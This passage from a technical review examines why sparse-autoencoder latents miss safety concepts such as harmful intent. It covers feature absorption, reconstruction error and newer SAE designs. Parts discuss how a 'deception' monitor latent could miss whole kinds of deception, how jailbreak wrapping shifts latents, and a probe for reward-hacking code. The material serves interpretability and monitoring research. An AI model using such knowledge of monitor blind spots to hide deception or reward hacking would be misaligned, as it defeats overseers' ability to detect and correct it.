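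Each latent's term depends on how strongly it fires and how far its decoder direction points along w. Tiwari and colleagues found that only 3 of the 16 latents most closely aligned with their truth probe were among the 16 that their method selected for contributing most to the probe's reading. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar with linear safety classifiers trained on SAE latents. They put prompts into new contexts or formats and selected the latents whose values shifted consistently. On Gemma 3 4B, these latents contributed on average about 11 times as much to the change in score as other latents with equally large weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, they contributed about 17 times as much.

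The bias term is the same for every prompt, and some latents fire on almost any text, so the important quantity is each term's difference from its value on harmless prompts, preferably ones about the same subject. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses differences between matched pairs to split a safety probe's score across the coordinates of the activation. The subtraction cancels any constant.

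The split applies to one token at a time. If a classifier takes each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, the values come from different tokens and no longer add up to the score of any real activation. The token that ends the user's turn is a convenient choice for harmful intent.

### Two missed prompts

Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 1. It gives 3.0 to both a request for a poison recipe and a request for help with blackmail. The main latent for harmful intent is off for both prompts, and the decoder bias contributes nothing to either score.

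| Source of the score | Poison prompt | Blackmail prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 0 | 0 |
| One other latent | 1.9 | 0 |
| Many latents, small amounts each | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On the poison prompt, one other latent supplies 63% of the score. The reconstruction alone would score 2.4, so the probe would still flag the prompt. This is consistent with absorption, although a few other causes could produce the same numbers. On the blackmail prompt, 87% of the score comes from the reconstruction error and the reconstruction would score only 0.4, so relabelling latents could not recover that detection.

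A score could also come mostly from many latents that each contribute a little, such as 2.5 from 40 latents with none contributing more than 0.1. A perfect SAE would produce this pattern if harmful intent were a sum of many weak signals. Hedging, or absorption shared among many specific latents, could also produce it, so this pattern narrows down the cause less than the other two do.

A small net entry such as 0.5 could be the sum of +2.0 from some latents and −1.5 from others, so it helps to report the positive and negative parts separately. The 0.6 in the error on the poison prompt may be the part of the dominant latent's contribution lost to shrinkage, rather than a separate loss. If shrinkage makes that latent write only 76% of what it should, its full contribution would be 2.5, which is 0.6 more than it wrote, and the error would point along its decoder direction.

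To find why the SAE missed the blackmail prompt, one can compare the prompt's error term with the error term on harmful prompts that the main latent catches. If the error term accounts for most of the score on those prompts too, the SAE probably lacks the direction. If it does so only on missed prompts, some latent can write the direction but failed to do so here, perhaps because its pre-activation fell just below a JumpReLU threshold. Checking the pre-activation would show whether this happened.

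### Checks on the verdict

Some latent always has the largest contribution, so the procedure needs a chance baseline. Dvořák measured 3% with a random direction, which makes his 12% for capitalisation weak evidence and his 53% for spelling strong evidence. Random directions lie largely where activations hardly vary, so they set too low a baseline. For harmful intent, a stricter comparison would use probes trained on the same prompts with shuffled labels.

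Choosing the main latent raises a similar problem, because among thousands of latents some will match any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents' values that preserve their correlations but are generated without using the labels. A latent passes only if it predicts the label better than its knockoff by a sufficient margin. In a sentiment task on the small model Pythia-70M, 129 of 512 latents passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

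The method is less suited to finding absorption. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, which would discard most of the rare, specific latents that absorb a general one. The copies also come from a Gaussian distribution, whereas most latents are zero on most inputs. And a latent may fail the test because there was too little data to detect its contribution, so failing doesn't establish the paper's claim that the other 75% are noise.

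The assigned cause also depends on the probe direction w, and many different directions can classify the same prompts well. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for truth with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the latents with the largest weights changed. Of the top 30 in the unpenalised probe, only about 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. An analyst could therefore attribute the same missed prompt to quite different latents, depending on the penalty. An assigned cause should be accepted only if it stays the same under a different penalty and with a second probe trained on other data.

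The main weakness of the projection metric is that it can report absorption even when no general feature exists. A second probe can address this if its training set leaves out the kind of harm in question. Suppose the dominant latent on the poison prompt fires on poison requests. Training the second probe on fraud, blackmail and other harms, but not poison, gives a new direction along which to recalculate the latent's contribution. If the model has a general harmful-intent feature and the poison latent has absorbed it, the latent still writes along this new direction. But if the model stores each harm along its own perpendicular direction, the new probe has no component along the poison direction, and the contribution drops to zero.

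The suspected child must also imply the parent. Counting how often the poison latent fires at the same token on harmless prompts, including toxicology homework and crime fiction, tests this. If it fires on them often, it represents a topic, and its contribution along w reflects a correlation in the training data. A few such firings are acceptable because absorption does not require perfect nesting.

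Absorption can also be tested through the encoder. If absorption is the cause, the general latent is off because its encoder direction contains a negative component of the child. Subtracting the part of the poison latent's contribution to the activation that is perpendicular to w should therefore turn the general latent back on. In the two-feature example, the activation is p + c and the subtraction removes c, so the general latent's reading rises from 0 to 1. If the main latent of a real SAE stays off after this edit, the poison latent was probably not what kept it off.

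*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes each latent with three numbers, which measure how well its encoder matches the input, how far the latent is suppressed, and how much it matters causally. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe on these numbers for 50 latents had an AUROC of 0.788 for safety behaviour on individual prompts, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the raw values of 2,301 latents. Choosing the 50 latents by ablation gave the first probe an advantage, but the result still suggests that it is worth measuring why a latent is inactive.

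None of these checks establishes that the model uses the direction, which requires ablation. In the truth experiment, removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading by 16%, while removing the 16 that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed it by 5%. However, the first removal changed only half as many answers as the second. For harmful intent, one could ask the model for a one-word judgement of the request, remove the suspected latent, and then repeat the removal after deleting the latent's component along w, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". If only the first removal changes the judgement, the model relies on the general direction inside the specific latent.

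### Comparing four classifiers

Where researchers have published only overall scores, a coarser comparison is possible between a dense probe on the activations, a dense probe on the reconstructions, a k-sparse probe and a single latent, in that order. Each step removes some of the information available to the previous detector.

| Step | What the classifier loses | What could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
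| Activation to reconstruction | The error term | Missing latents, weak latents cut off by a threshold, other reconstruction failures |
| Reconstruction to k latents | All but k latents | Concepts made of many parts, splitting or absorption among many latents, hedging, a poor choice of latents |
| k latents to one | All but the main latent | Splitting, absorption or composition involving a few latents, hedging |

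Ideal absorption leaves the reconstruction complete, so it cannot cause the drop from activation to reconstruction. Its effects appear in the later steps, mixed with those of splitting, hedging and composite concepts. The later drops together therefore give only an upper limit on absorption.

Suppose a latent for harmful intent never fires on harmless prompts, but also fails to fire on 30% of harmful ones because narrower latents have absorbed them. Its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, counting ties as half. A k-sparse probe that includes the narrower latents scores 1.0 on familiar prompts. It scores 0.95 on an OOD test if 10% of the harmful prompts there concern harms whose latents the probe did not select. The dense probe scores 1.0 on both sets of prompts, with either activations or reconstructions as input. Absorption alone could thus produce weak single latents and k-sparse probes that do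 well only on familiar prompts.

The four classifiers are not strictly ordered by expressiveness. A probe with direction u on the reconstruction gives latent j the weight u·dⱼ, so it cannot set thousands of weights independently. A k-sparse probe can choose its k weights freely, so it might beat the probe on the reconstruction. Adding a linear probe on all latents would help, since it can match any linear probe on the reconstruction and any k-sparse probe.

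A small first drop is also no evidence of good latents, as the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed.

### What the harmful-intent figures allow

In Smith and colleagues' published figures for familiar prompts, replacing the activation with the reconstruction lowered the dense probe's AUROC by at most 0.0024. Yet they report in their summary that single latents could not fit even the training set. Almost all of a single latent's shortfall on these prompts must therefore arise after reconstruction, from the way the SAE divides the concept among its latents. The k-sparse probes were nearly perfect with 5 to 20 latents, so the evidence was concentrated in a small part of the dictionary. Absorption could explain all of this shortfall, but splitting or a composite concept would fit the scores equally well.

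On the OOD prompts, reconstruction accounts for part of the gap. The dense probe's score falls from 0.999 to about 0.951 with the original SAE and 0.960 with the fine-tuned one. Ideal absorption explains none of this drop. Its share of the whole gap depends on the scores of the k-sparse probes and single latents, which Smith and colleagues give only in plots. The next table shows what different scores would imply for the fine-tuned SAE. The scores in its left column are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that the drops add up.

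| Assumed OOD score of the sparse probe | Gap to the dense probe | Share lost in reconstruction | Most that absorption could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.049 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.85 | 0.149 | 26% | 74% |

Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe, but it reduced the OOD loss in reconstruction only from 0.048 to 0.039, about a fifth. If fine-tuning had helped mainly by supplying a direction the original SAE lacked, the loss in reconstruction should have fallen by more. It seems more likely that fine-tuning gathered information already in the reconstruction into fewer, cleaner latents. This inference is weak because it rests on two rounded figures from a noisy experiment.

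The 0.048 also needs careful interpretation, because accuracy on unfamiliar prompts does not measure how much information a reconstruction retains. A probe trained on reconstructions may learn a different direction from one trained on activations, and that direction may generalise worse even if the reconstruction has lost nothing. Two extra measurements would distinguish lost information from a direction that generalises worse. One applies the original probe to the reconstruction without retraining, which removes exactly w·e from each score. The other trains a probe on the reconstructions of some OOD prompts and tests it on the rest. If that probe reached 0.999, the reconstructions had kept the information, but the original training prompts were not enough for a probe to find it.

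Real parent and child features also vary in strength, so absorption can contribute somewhat to the drop in reconstruction. But the parent's direction remains present, so absorption is more likely to make the ranking of prompts less accurate than to hide prompts entirely. It is therefore probably not the main cause of the drop.

### Breakdowns of other safety probes

No published study appears to have split a harmful-intent score into the contributions of latents and error, and then tested the missed prompts for absorption. Several studies from 2026 do parts of this for safety-related concepts.

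Tiwari and colleagues come closest, in an appendix on reward hacking. They took an existing probe for Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code with hardcoded answers to the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 1.00 of the probe's margin of 3.84, and the other 2.84, or 74%, was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 latents chosen for their contribution to the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. Anyone who examined only the latents would have wrongly thought that the latents explained the probe. The researchers conclude that one must check whether the SAE contains a probe's signal before interpreting the SAE's latents.

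This is the blackmail pattern in a real model, and it shows that the error can contain most of the evidence for a safety-relevant concept. However, the result comes from one probe and one SAE. A smaller margin also doesn't necessarily mean worse detection, since a probe retrained on the reconstruction could scale up its weights. Tiwari and colleagues did not look for a main latent for reward hacking, so we can't tell from this result whether absorption contributed to the remaining 26%.

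Mei and Ma's classifiers read the latents directly, so their scores have no error term. Mei and Ma used 1,800 labelled prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset and selected 20 latents per case by their response to rewrapping. On variants not used in the selection, these latents carried 43% of the total contribution to the change in score on Gemma 3 4B and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B. The change is therefore fairly concentrated, but much of it lies outside any 20 latents chosen this way. Latents chosen directly for their contribution to the score kept more than 90%.

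Mei and Ma's design would suit missed detections well. One could compare a plain harmful request, on which the main latent fires, with the same request inside a jailbreak, on which it does not. The difference in scores would show which latents, if any, took over. When a latent stopped firing, they did not check whether another latent wrote its direction, so their results don't show whether absorption occurred.

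*Agent Safety From Within* describes a probe that learned a single distinction between safe and unsafe agent behaviour from six benchmarks. Half of the difference in score came from 23 coordinates for unsafe tool use and from 16 for harmful content. Those 23 coordinates accounted for 10.9% of the difference for harmful content, and those 16 accounted for 0.7% of the difference for unsafe tool use. The probe had evidently combined two largely separate signals under one label. An SAE with a good latent for each signal would look incomplete to anyone who expected a single latent for "unsafe". However, single coordinates have no special meaning in the residual stream, so a split over latents would be more informative.

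### An experiment that would settle it

The existing harmful-intent setup needs only small additions. Researchers would use Gemma 2 9B IT at layer 20, read the activation at the end of the user's turn, and choose the main latent using only the training prompts. They would then collect the harmful out-of-distribution prompts that two independently trained probes flag but the main latent misses. Finally, they would split each score relative to a harmless prompt on the same subject.

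A miss would count as absorption if it meets two conditions. One other latent must supply a large share of the score, clearly more than it does with shuffled labels, and that latent must pass the tests for nesting, a general direction and causal use. A miss with most of its score in the reconstruction error would count as a reconstruction failure. The remaining misses would go into one mixed category, because this procedure can't fully separate splitting, composite concepts, hedging and shared absorption. With 400 missed prompts, the 95% margin of error on each share would be at most about five percentage points.

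Two controls would test whether the procedure's verdicts are reliable. First-letter spelling is a positive control, because ablation has already confirmed absorption there. The negative control could be an arbitrary category, such as texts about football, cheese or volcanoes. A probe trained to recognise this category should do well, but any single latent should miss most of the cases, with other latents supplying the probe's score in those cases. The model has no general feature for such a category, so if the procedure reports absorption there, its verdicts on harmful intent mean little.

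## What changes when absorption is reduced

If absorption were the main reason SAEs miss concepts, SAEs with much less of it should detect concepts much better. Several newer designs have much less absorption, so comparing them with ordinary SAEs at the same L0 tests this prediction.

### How a Matryoshka SAE works

The best-studied of these designs is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and defined five nested dictionaries, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents.

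1. The encoder computes every latent's value once, and BatchTopK keeps the largest values.
2. The decoder produces five reconstructions, each using only the active latents in one of the dictionaries.
3. The loss adds up the five squared errors with equal weights.

Latents in the smallest dictionary contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 latents contribute only to the fifth. To see why this protects general latents, suppose the input is again p + c, with the parent's latent in the smallest dictionary and the child's among the last 34,816.

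| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of each of the four smaller dictionaries | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the five errors | 4 | 8 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training measures only the full dictionary's error, so absorption lets one fewer latent fire without increasing that error. Under nested training, the total error on this input doubles if the parent's latent stays off.

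The protection against absorption depends on where the two latents are in the dictionary. If both are among the last 34,816, every reconstruction contains either both or neither, so training discourages absorption no more than it does in an ordinary SAE. The smallest dictionary will mostly hold common, strong features, because these reduce the error most. Bussmann and colleagues trained on the Pile, where harmful requests are rare. A general latent for harmful intent could therefore end up in the last group with the latents for specific harms, where it would not be protected from absorption by them.

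In simpler settings, Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption as intended. On synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when child features were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent skipped both names, which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent still fired on both.

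### Scores at matched L0

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The scores below are for an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A tenfold reduction in absorption should improve detection greatly if absorption is what limits it. If a latent never fires wrongly and the absorption rate is the share of positive examples it misses, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples would rise from 75.5% to 97.5%. This gain is an upper estimate, because the absorption score also counts partial absorption, where the latent still fires.

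Bussmann and colleagues tested detection on 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, using the single most relevant latent for each. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. The direction of the effect fits the prediction, but its size does not. Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing scores in SAEBench fall within a narrow range across all designs, widths and values of L0, and that the test distinguishes poorly between them. The two studies share authors and most of their SAEs, so they are not independent.

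The probing test may hide some of the damage from absorption because it averages each latent's value over all the tokens in a text. A latent for French that fails to fire on a few French words would still have a high average on a French paragraph. Absorption could do more harm to the detection of harmful intent if the classifier reads only the token at the end of the user's turn, since other tokens can't compensate when a latent fails to fire there.

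SAEBench contains a more direct counterexample. ReLU SAEs have the worst absorption of the seven designs, yet those with 65,536 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores. Absorption falls as L0 rises, so these SAEs may have had little of it. Even so, the designs rank differently on absorption than on detection. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight SAEBench measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, including absorption and sparse probing, but often lost that lead above 200.

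Bussmann and colleagues also ran the chess test described earlier. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above that. They note that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. Board positions may also contain few nested features, which would leave little absorption to remove. The result shows that a design built to prevent absorption need not improve the recovery of known features.

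### Varying one part of the training

Matryoshka training reduces absorption, feature splitting and the overlap between decoder directions, so a gain in probing could come from any of the three. Variants that differ in only one part of the training provide a better test of causation, and Bussmann and colleagues trained several, each on 200 million tokens.

One measure should be especially sensitive to absorption. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male professors and female nurses. They then set a small number of gender latents to zero and check how well the classifier separates the two professions on balanced data. If other latents have absorbed part of the gender direction, some of the bias will remain.

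Two variants weakened the nesting, either by using three dictionaries instead of five or by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Both had more absorption than the standard Matryoshka SAE and did worse at removing the bias, as the theory predicts.

A third variant prevented the errors of larger dictionaries from influencing the latents of smaller ones. At low L0 it had less absorption than the standard version, but it did worse at both sparse probing and removing the bias. Reducing absorption can therefore coincide with worse detection. The variant's reconstructions were also less useful to the language model, which may have outweighed any benefit from lower absorption.

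### What nesting costs

In the main experiment, Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train and explained two percentage points less variance. The model's next-token predictions worsened less than one might expect from that gap, and at higher L0 they were about equally good with reconstructions from either design.

Hedging is a more serious problem for a detector. The smallest dictionary has 2,048 latents, within the range where *Feature Hedging* found the most mixing of correlated features. A protected latent for harmful intent might miss fewer kinds of harm but also fire on harmless medical or legal questions, causing false alarms.

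Nesting may also make specific features easier to lose. In Zhang and colleagues' model of word families, an SAE stops distinguishing apples from pears once the penalty per latent passes a threshold. They argue heuristically that if nesting fixes one latent on the shared "fruit" direction, the threshold falls to α², which is half its usual value when there are two active children.

### Trees, distilled cores and orthogonal latents

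*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the encoder. During training, the SAE assigns latents to parents, and a child latent can fire only if its parent fires. A child therefore can't fire in place of its own parent, though a latent assigned elsewhere in the tree still may. The loss sums the errors of successive layers of the tree, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. At an L0 of 80, the design matched or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and the effect of reconstruction on the model's predictions.

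The same work shows that a parent latent that always fires with its children isn't necessarily a good detector. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it appeared to be the parent of a latent for politics. Another latent had no discernible meaning but fired on 20% of all tokens, which made it look like a parent of many others. Such latents have few gaps only because they fire so readily.

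Martin-Linares and Ling try to improve Matryoshka SAEs by keeping the latents that prove useful. After each round of training, they rank the latents in the smallest dictionary by their influence on the model's next-token loss and keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total influence. The next round starts with those latents' encoder directions frozen and everything else reset. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained, and SAEs trained around them scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures.

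In the main version, these 197 core latents are exempt from the sparsity limit. This removes the incentive to turn them off, but an SAE with a nominal L0 of 40 can then have up to 237 active latents on a token. Higher L0 reduces absorption by itself, so the other version, which limits the core latents too, gives a fairer comparison.

The selection rule would also tend to exclude latents for harmful intent. It scores each latent by a high percentile of its influence over many tokens (Martin-Linares and Ling give the 99th as an example). At that percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however much it matters on the tokens where it does fire.

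A simpler approach penalises overlap between decoder directions. In the two-feature example, an absorbing child latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent latent, while correctly separated latents have a similarity of zero. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 at each training step, finds each latent's highest similarity to another in its group, and adds the average of the squared values to the loss. With 65,536 latents there are eight groups, so a given pair is compared on about one step in eight.

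At an L0 of 70 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption by 65% compared with traditional SAEs. Explained variance was slightly lower than for a BatchTopK SAE but about 2% higher than for a Matryoshka SAE, and the added computation was negligible. Performance on removing spurious correlations improved by 6%. Performance on the other SAEBench tasks, including sparse probing, was on a par with other designs, so removing about two thirds of the absorption had no clear effect on the detection of ordinary concepts.

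The penalty applies to every overlap between latents, although some of the model's own features may overlap. Two later methods are more selective. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that a second SAE can rebuild from a few others. *C²R* (2026) scales its penalty with how strongly the overlapping latents fire, partly to avoid destroying rare ones. Preserving rare latents would matter for harmful requests, which are rare in most training text.

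### Compared with other changes

SAEs have also changed in ways not aimed at absorption, which gives the effects above some scale.

| Change | Absorption | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka training, L0 of 40 | Falls from 0.49 to 0.05 | Small gain for single latents |
| Orthogonality penalty, L0 of 70 | Falls by 65% | About the same |
| Higher L0 | Falls | Best single-latent scores in ReLU SAEs above 200 |
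| Wider dictionary | Rises, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs | Little change |
| Fine-tuning on chat data | Not measured | Closes about half the gap on harmful intent |

Dvořák's audit of Gemma Scope showed that raising L0 can lower absorption about as much as a new SAE design. But a higher L0 also lets latents represent more of everything else and tends to make them harder to interpret, so a gain in detection at high L0 is weak evidence about the effect of absorption.

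Detection can apparently improve without any attempt to reduce absorption. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) lets latents take negative values, so one latent can represent both ends of a scale, such as male and female. The paper reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a set of seven probing and steering tasks across four language models.

The broadest evidence on newer designs is less encouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight designs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, two of the same researchers, adds that newer designs had improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, but that this did not carry over to probing under difficult conditions. It concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

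That result is only indirect evidence about absorption. The post describes a trend over successive designs without naming them or giving their absorption scores. Most new designs at the time, including TopK and JumpReLU, were meant to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. A flat trend across such designs shows that better reconstruction did not help, but a single design with much less absorption would have changed the trend very little.

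Kantamneni and colleagues also used 16 or 128 latents in their probes, enough to include many of the specific latents that absorb a general one. Absorption should harm single latents most, but they did not test single latents in this comparison.

### No test on harmful intent

None of these comparisons measured whether designs with less absorption are better at detecting harmful intent or any other safety concept. The closest is an SAEBench test on dangerous biology. It selects latents that fire on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia, forces them to negative values whenever they fire, and checks whether the model gets questions about dangerous biology wrong while still answering other questions correctly. ReLU SAEs did about as well as the other designs on this test despite their high absorption. But the test measures how well knowledge of a topic can be removed, which doesn't require a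 latent that fires on requests to make a pathogen but not on questions about how one spreads.

First letters are useful for showing that a change in training can keep a general latent intact, but they are close to a worst case for absorption because their nesting is perfect. Success on first letters therefore doesn't show that a design helps where nesting is loose. The design also can't help if the SAE has no general latent for the concept or the model has no feature for it.

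A different weakness of topic benchmarks is that they test probes on more text from the same datasets, and a text about nursing, for example, contains many words that give its topic away. On harmful intent, probes with several latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts and fell behind mainly on unfamiliar ones. The bias-removal test is closer to that situation because a correlation in its training data no longer holds at test time, and both Matryoshka SAEs and the orthogonality penalty brought clear gains on it. It is therefore plausible that less absorption would help with unfamiliar harmful prompts, but removing a known bias by hand is easier than detecting a concept in a new setting.

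A direct test would be to train ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on the same chat data at the same L0, for the model and layer that Smith and colleagues used. If absorption is the main cause, the Matryoshka SAE's best single latent should detect many more of the unfamiliar harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate. If the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption but detected no more of these prompts, most of the shortfall would have to have another cause.

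## Consequences for interpretability as a safety tool

Researchers do not yet know how many of the missed detections of harmful intent each of these causes explains. But the cause matters to anyone monitoring a model with an SAE, because it determines what they can infer from an inactive latent and whether a better SAE would help.

### What an inactive latent shows

Suppose an overseer monitors a latent labelled "deception" that has no false positives and fires on 70% of deceptive statements. If its misses were random, a model that made five deceptive statements would go undetected 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Under absorption, the latent instead fails to fire on whole kinds of deception that have their own latents. If those kinds make up the missing 30% and each model uses only one kind, 30% of deceptive models go undetected, however many statements they make. An inactive latent is then good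 evidence against only the kinds of deception it is known to detect.

The overseer might recover the absorbed cases by using the decoder direction of the "deception" latent as a probe, which would need no labels. This could work because ideal absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unchanged. In a real SAE, overlapping features would add noise to the probe's readings, and hedging would contaminate the direction itself.

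Pearce, in *All of Michael Pearce's Comments + Replies*, suggests a related check, which he calls hacky. He would compare the texts that score highest along a latent's encoder direction with those that score highest along its decoder direction, and treat differences between the two lists as a sign of absorption. For the "starts with S" latent, "short" could appear on the decoder list but not on the encoder list.

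If the deception direction is in the reconstruction error, the overseer could read every active latent on every prompt without finding it. A dense probe could still detect it, but only if someone had collected examples of deception. Both methods would miss a concept that nobody anticipated if it was also in the error. Training a second SAE on the error might recover some such concepts.

If deception is a composite of many features, even a better SAE will not provide a single latent to monitor or switch off. The overseer would need a weighted combination of latents, and choosing the weights normally requires labelled examples, as training a dense probe does. The advantage over a probe is that the overseer could see which latents triggered the alarm.

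Concepts that occupy several dimensions also need more than one latent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found many curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B by processing SAE directions after training. It still considers SAEs useful for decomposing activations, but it is developing architectures designed to find such structures directly.

### Gaps in circuits

Absorption can also mislead researchers who trace circuits through latents. For most words that start with S, a circuit for the spelling task would contain the "starts with S" latent. For "short", that latent is off, so the circuit would lead straight from the "short" latent to the letter. An analyst might conclude that the model had memorised the spelling of that word, although ablation showed that the model relies on the general "starts with S" direction. Similarly, a circuit for a weapons request could lead from a weapons latent to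 a refusal, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of harm.

A concept in the reconstruction error would be missing from the circuit's latents. Barez and colleagues explain that a substitute model built from cross-layer transcoders can match the original model's activations exactly on a given prompt, but only with an error correction at every layer and attention patterns copied from the original. When researchers replaced the activations of an 18-layer model entirely with transcoder reconstructions, its top prediction stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts. An exact match on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the latents explain the computation.

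### What researchers concluded about SAEs

Smith and colleagues announced in their 2025 post that they were making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Besides their own result on harmful intent, they cite negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it would be easier to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods. They speculate that the field has invested too much in SAEs.

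They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour, but they want further research to address specific defects instead of pursuing better reconstruction at a given sparsity. They find the progress of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption encouraging. New SAEs have continued to appear, including Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 collection for Google's Gemma 3 models that Barez and colleagues list among the main open resources.

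In December 2025, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change of strategy, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team can measure progress. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these fail. By that standard, researchers should try a dense probe first wherever they have labelled examples. Nanda, who leads the team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

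Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He agrees that these people should now be less optimistic. His own hopes were different, because he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already.

Another participant in the discussion, apparently a member of the DeepMind team, compares SAEs to clustering algorithms. The participant says that SAEs are good for a first look at a model or dataset but often leave things out or draw boundaries in odd places, and that a supervised method will probably work better once a researcher has a hypothesis. Marks agreed with most of this. Absorption fits the comparison, since a latent that fires on female names but not on "Lily" has an odd boundary.

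The participants disagree more about what interpretability is for. Tom McGrath objected to the DeepMind decision because, he argued, unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no dataset isolates the part that matters. For example, a model might give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the human believes. These are hard to separate with data because they differ only where the human is wrong.

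Marks's example of the second use is SHIFT, which he and others used to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions, as in the similar test described earlier. A person chooses which latents to remove by looking at what activates them, so the method needs no labelled data that separates gender from profession. In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, Marks accepts that simpler methods, such as deleting gendered words from the text, can match SHIFT on this task. He is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but thinks the argument for it still holds. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

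As in the earlier test, absorption could leave some of the gender bias in place after SHIFT, so rough interpretability is not enough for some of the tasks Marks has in mind.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, which would reconcile the positive and negative results. Absorption supports this distinction. A latent that fires on only half of the relevant texts can still help researchers notice a concept, but it would miss the other half if used as a detector. The argument does not extend to concepts in the reconstruction error, which no latent would reveal. Failing to find a concept among the latents is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

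### Where partial recovery was enough

Finding flaws in a dataset is the clearest case where a latent does not need good coverage. The question-mark latent that exposed a flaw in the harmful-intent data only had to fire more on one set of prompts than on the other. The researchers could confirm the problem by reading the prompts, even if the latent had missed some question marks. As Smith and colleagues point out, the flaw is in the data, so an existing SAE for a small model can help check data intended for a larger one.

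Simpler methods can find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe over pretraining text and read the passages that the probe scored highest, which revealed similar spurious cues. A person still has to read the passages, but this method does not require training an SAE.

Other SAE successes also turned out to have strong alternatives. Marks and his colleagues tested ways to uncover an objective deliberately trained into a model, and he reports that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline. The company Benchify wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions, a notation for matching text patterns. Prompting the model to avoid them made it neglect other instructions, whereas steering with SAE latents worked. Adam Karvonen, who worked on the project, later acknowledged that his team had not considered rejection sampling (discarding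 unsuitable outputs and trying again), which he expected to do well.

Marks concludes from the strong baselines that the original success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed, and that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than researchers thought. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. Semantic search doesn't look inside the model, so its success counts against interpretability in general. Reading the passages that a probe ranks highest is arguably an interpretability method itself, and its success mostly weakens the case for SAEs in particular.

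### Stability across training runs

Many latents disappear when someone retrains the SAE with a different random seed, which makes claims about them less useful. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. A latent for harmful requests would probably be in the second group.

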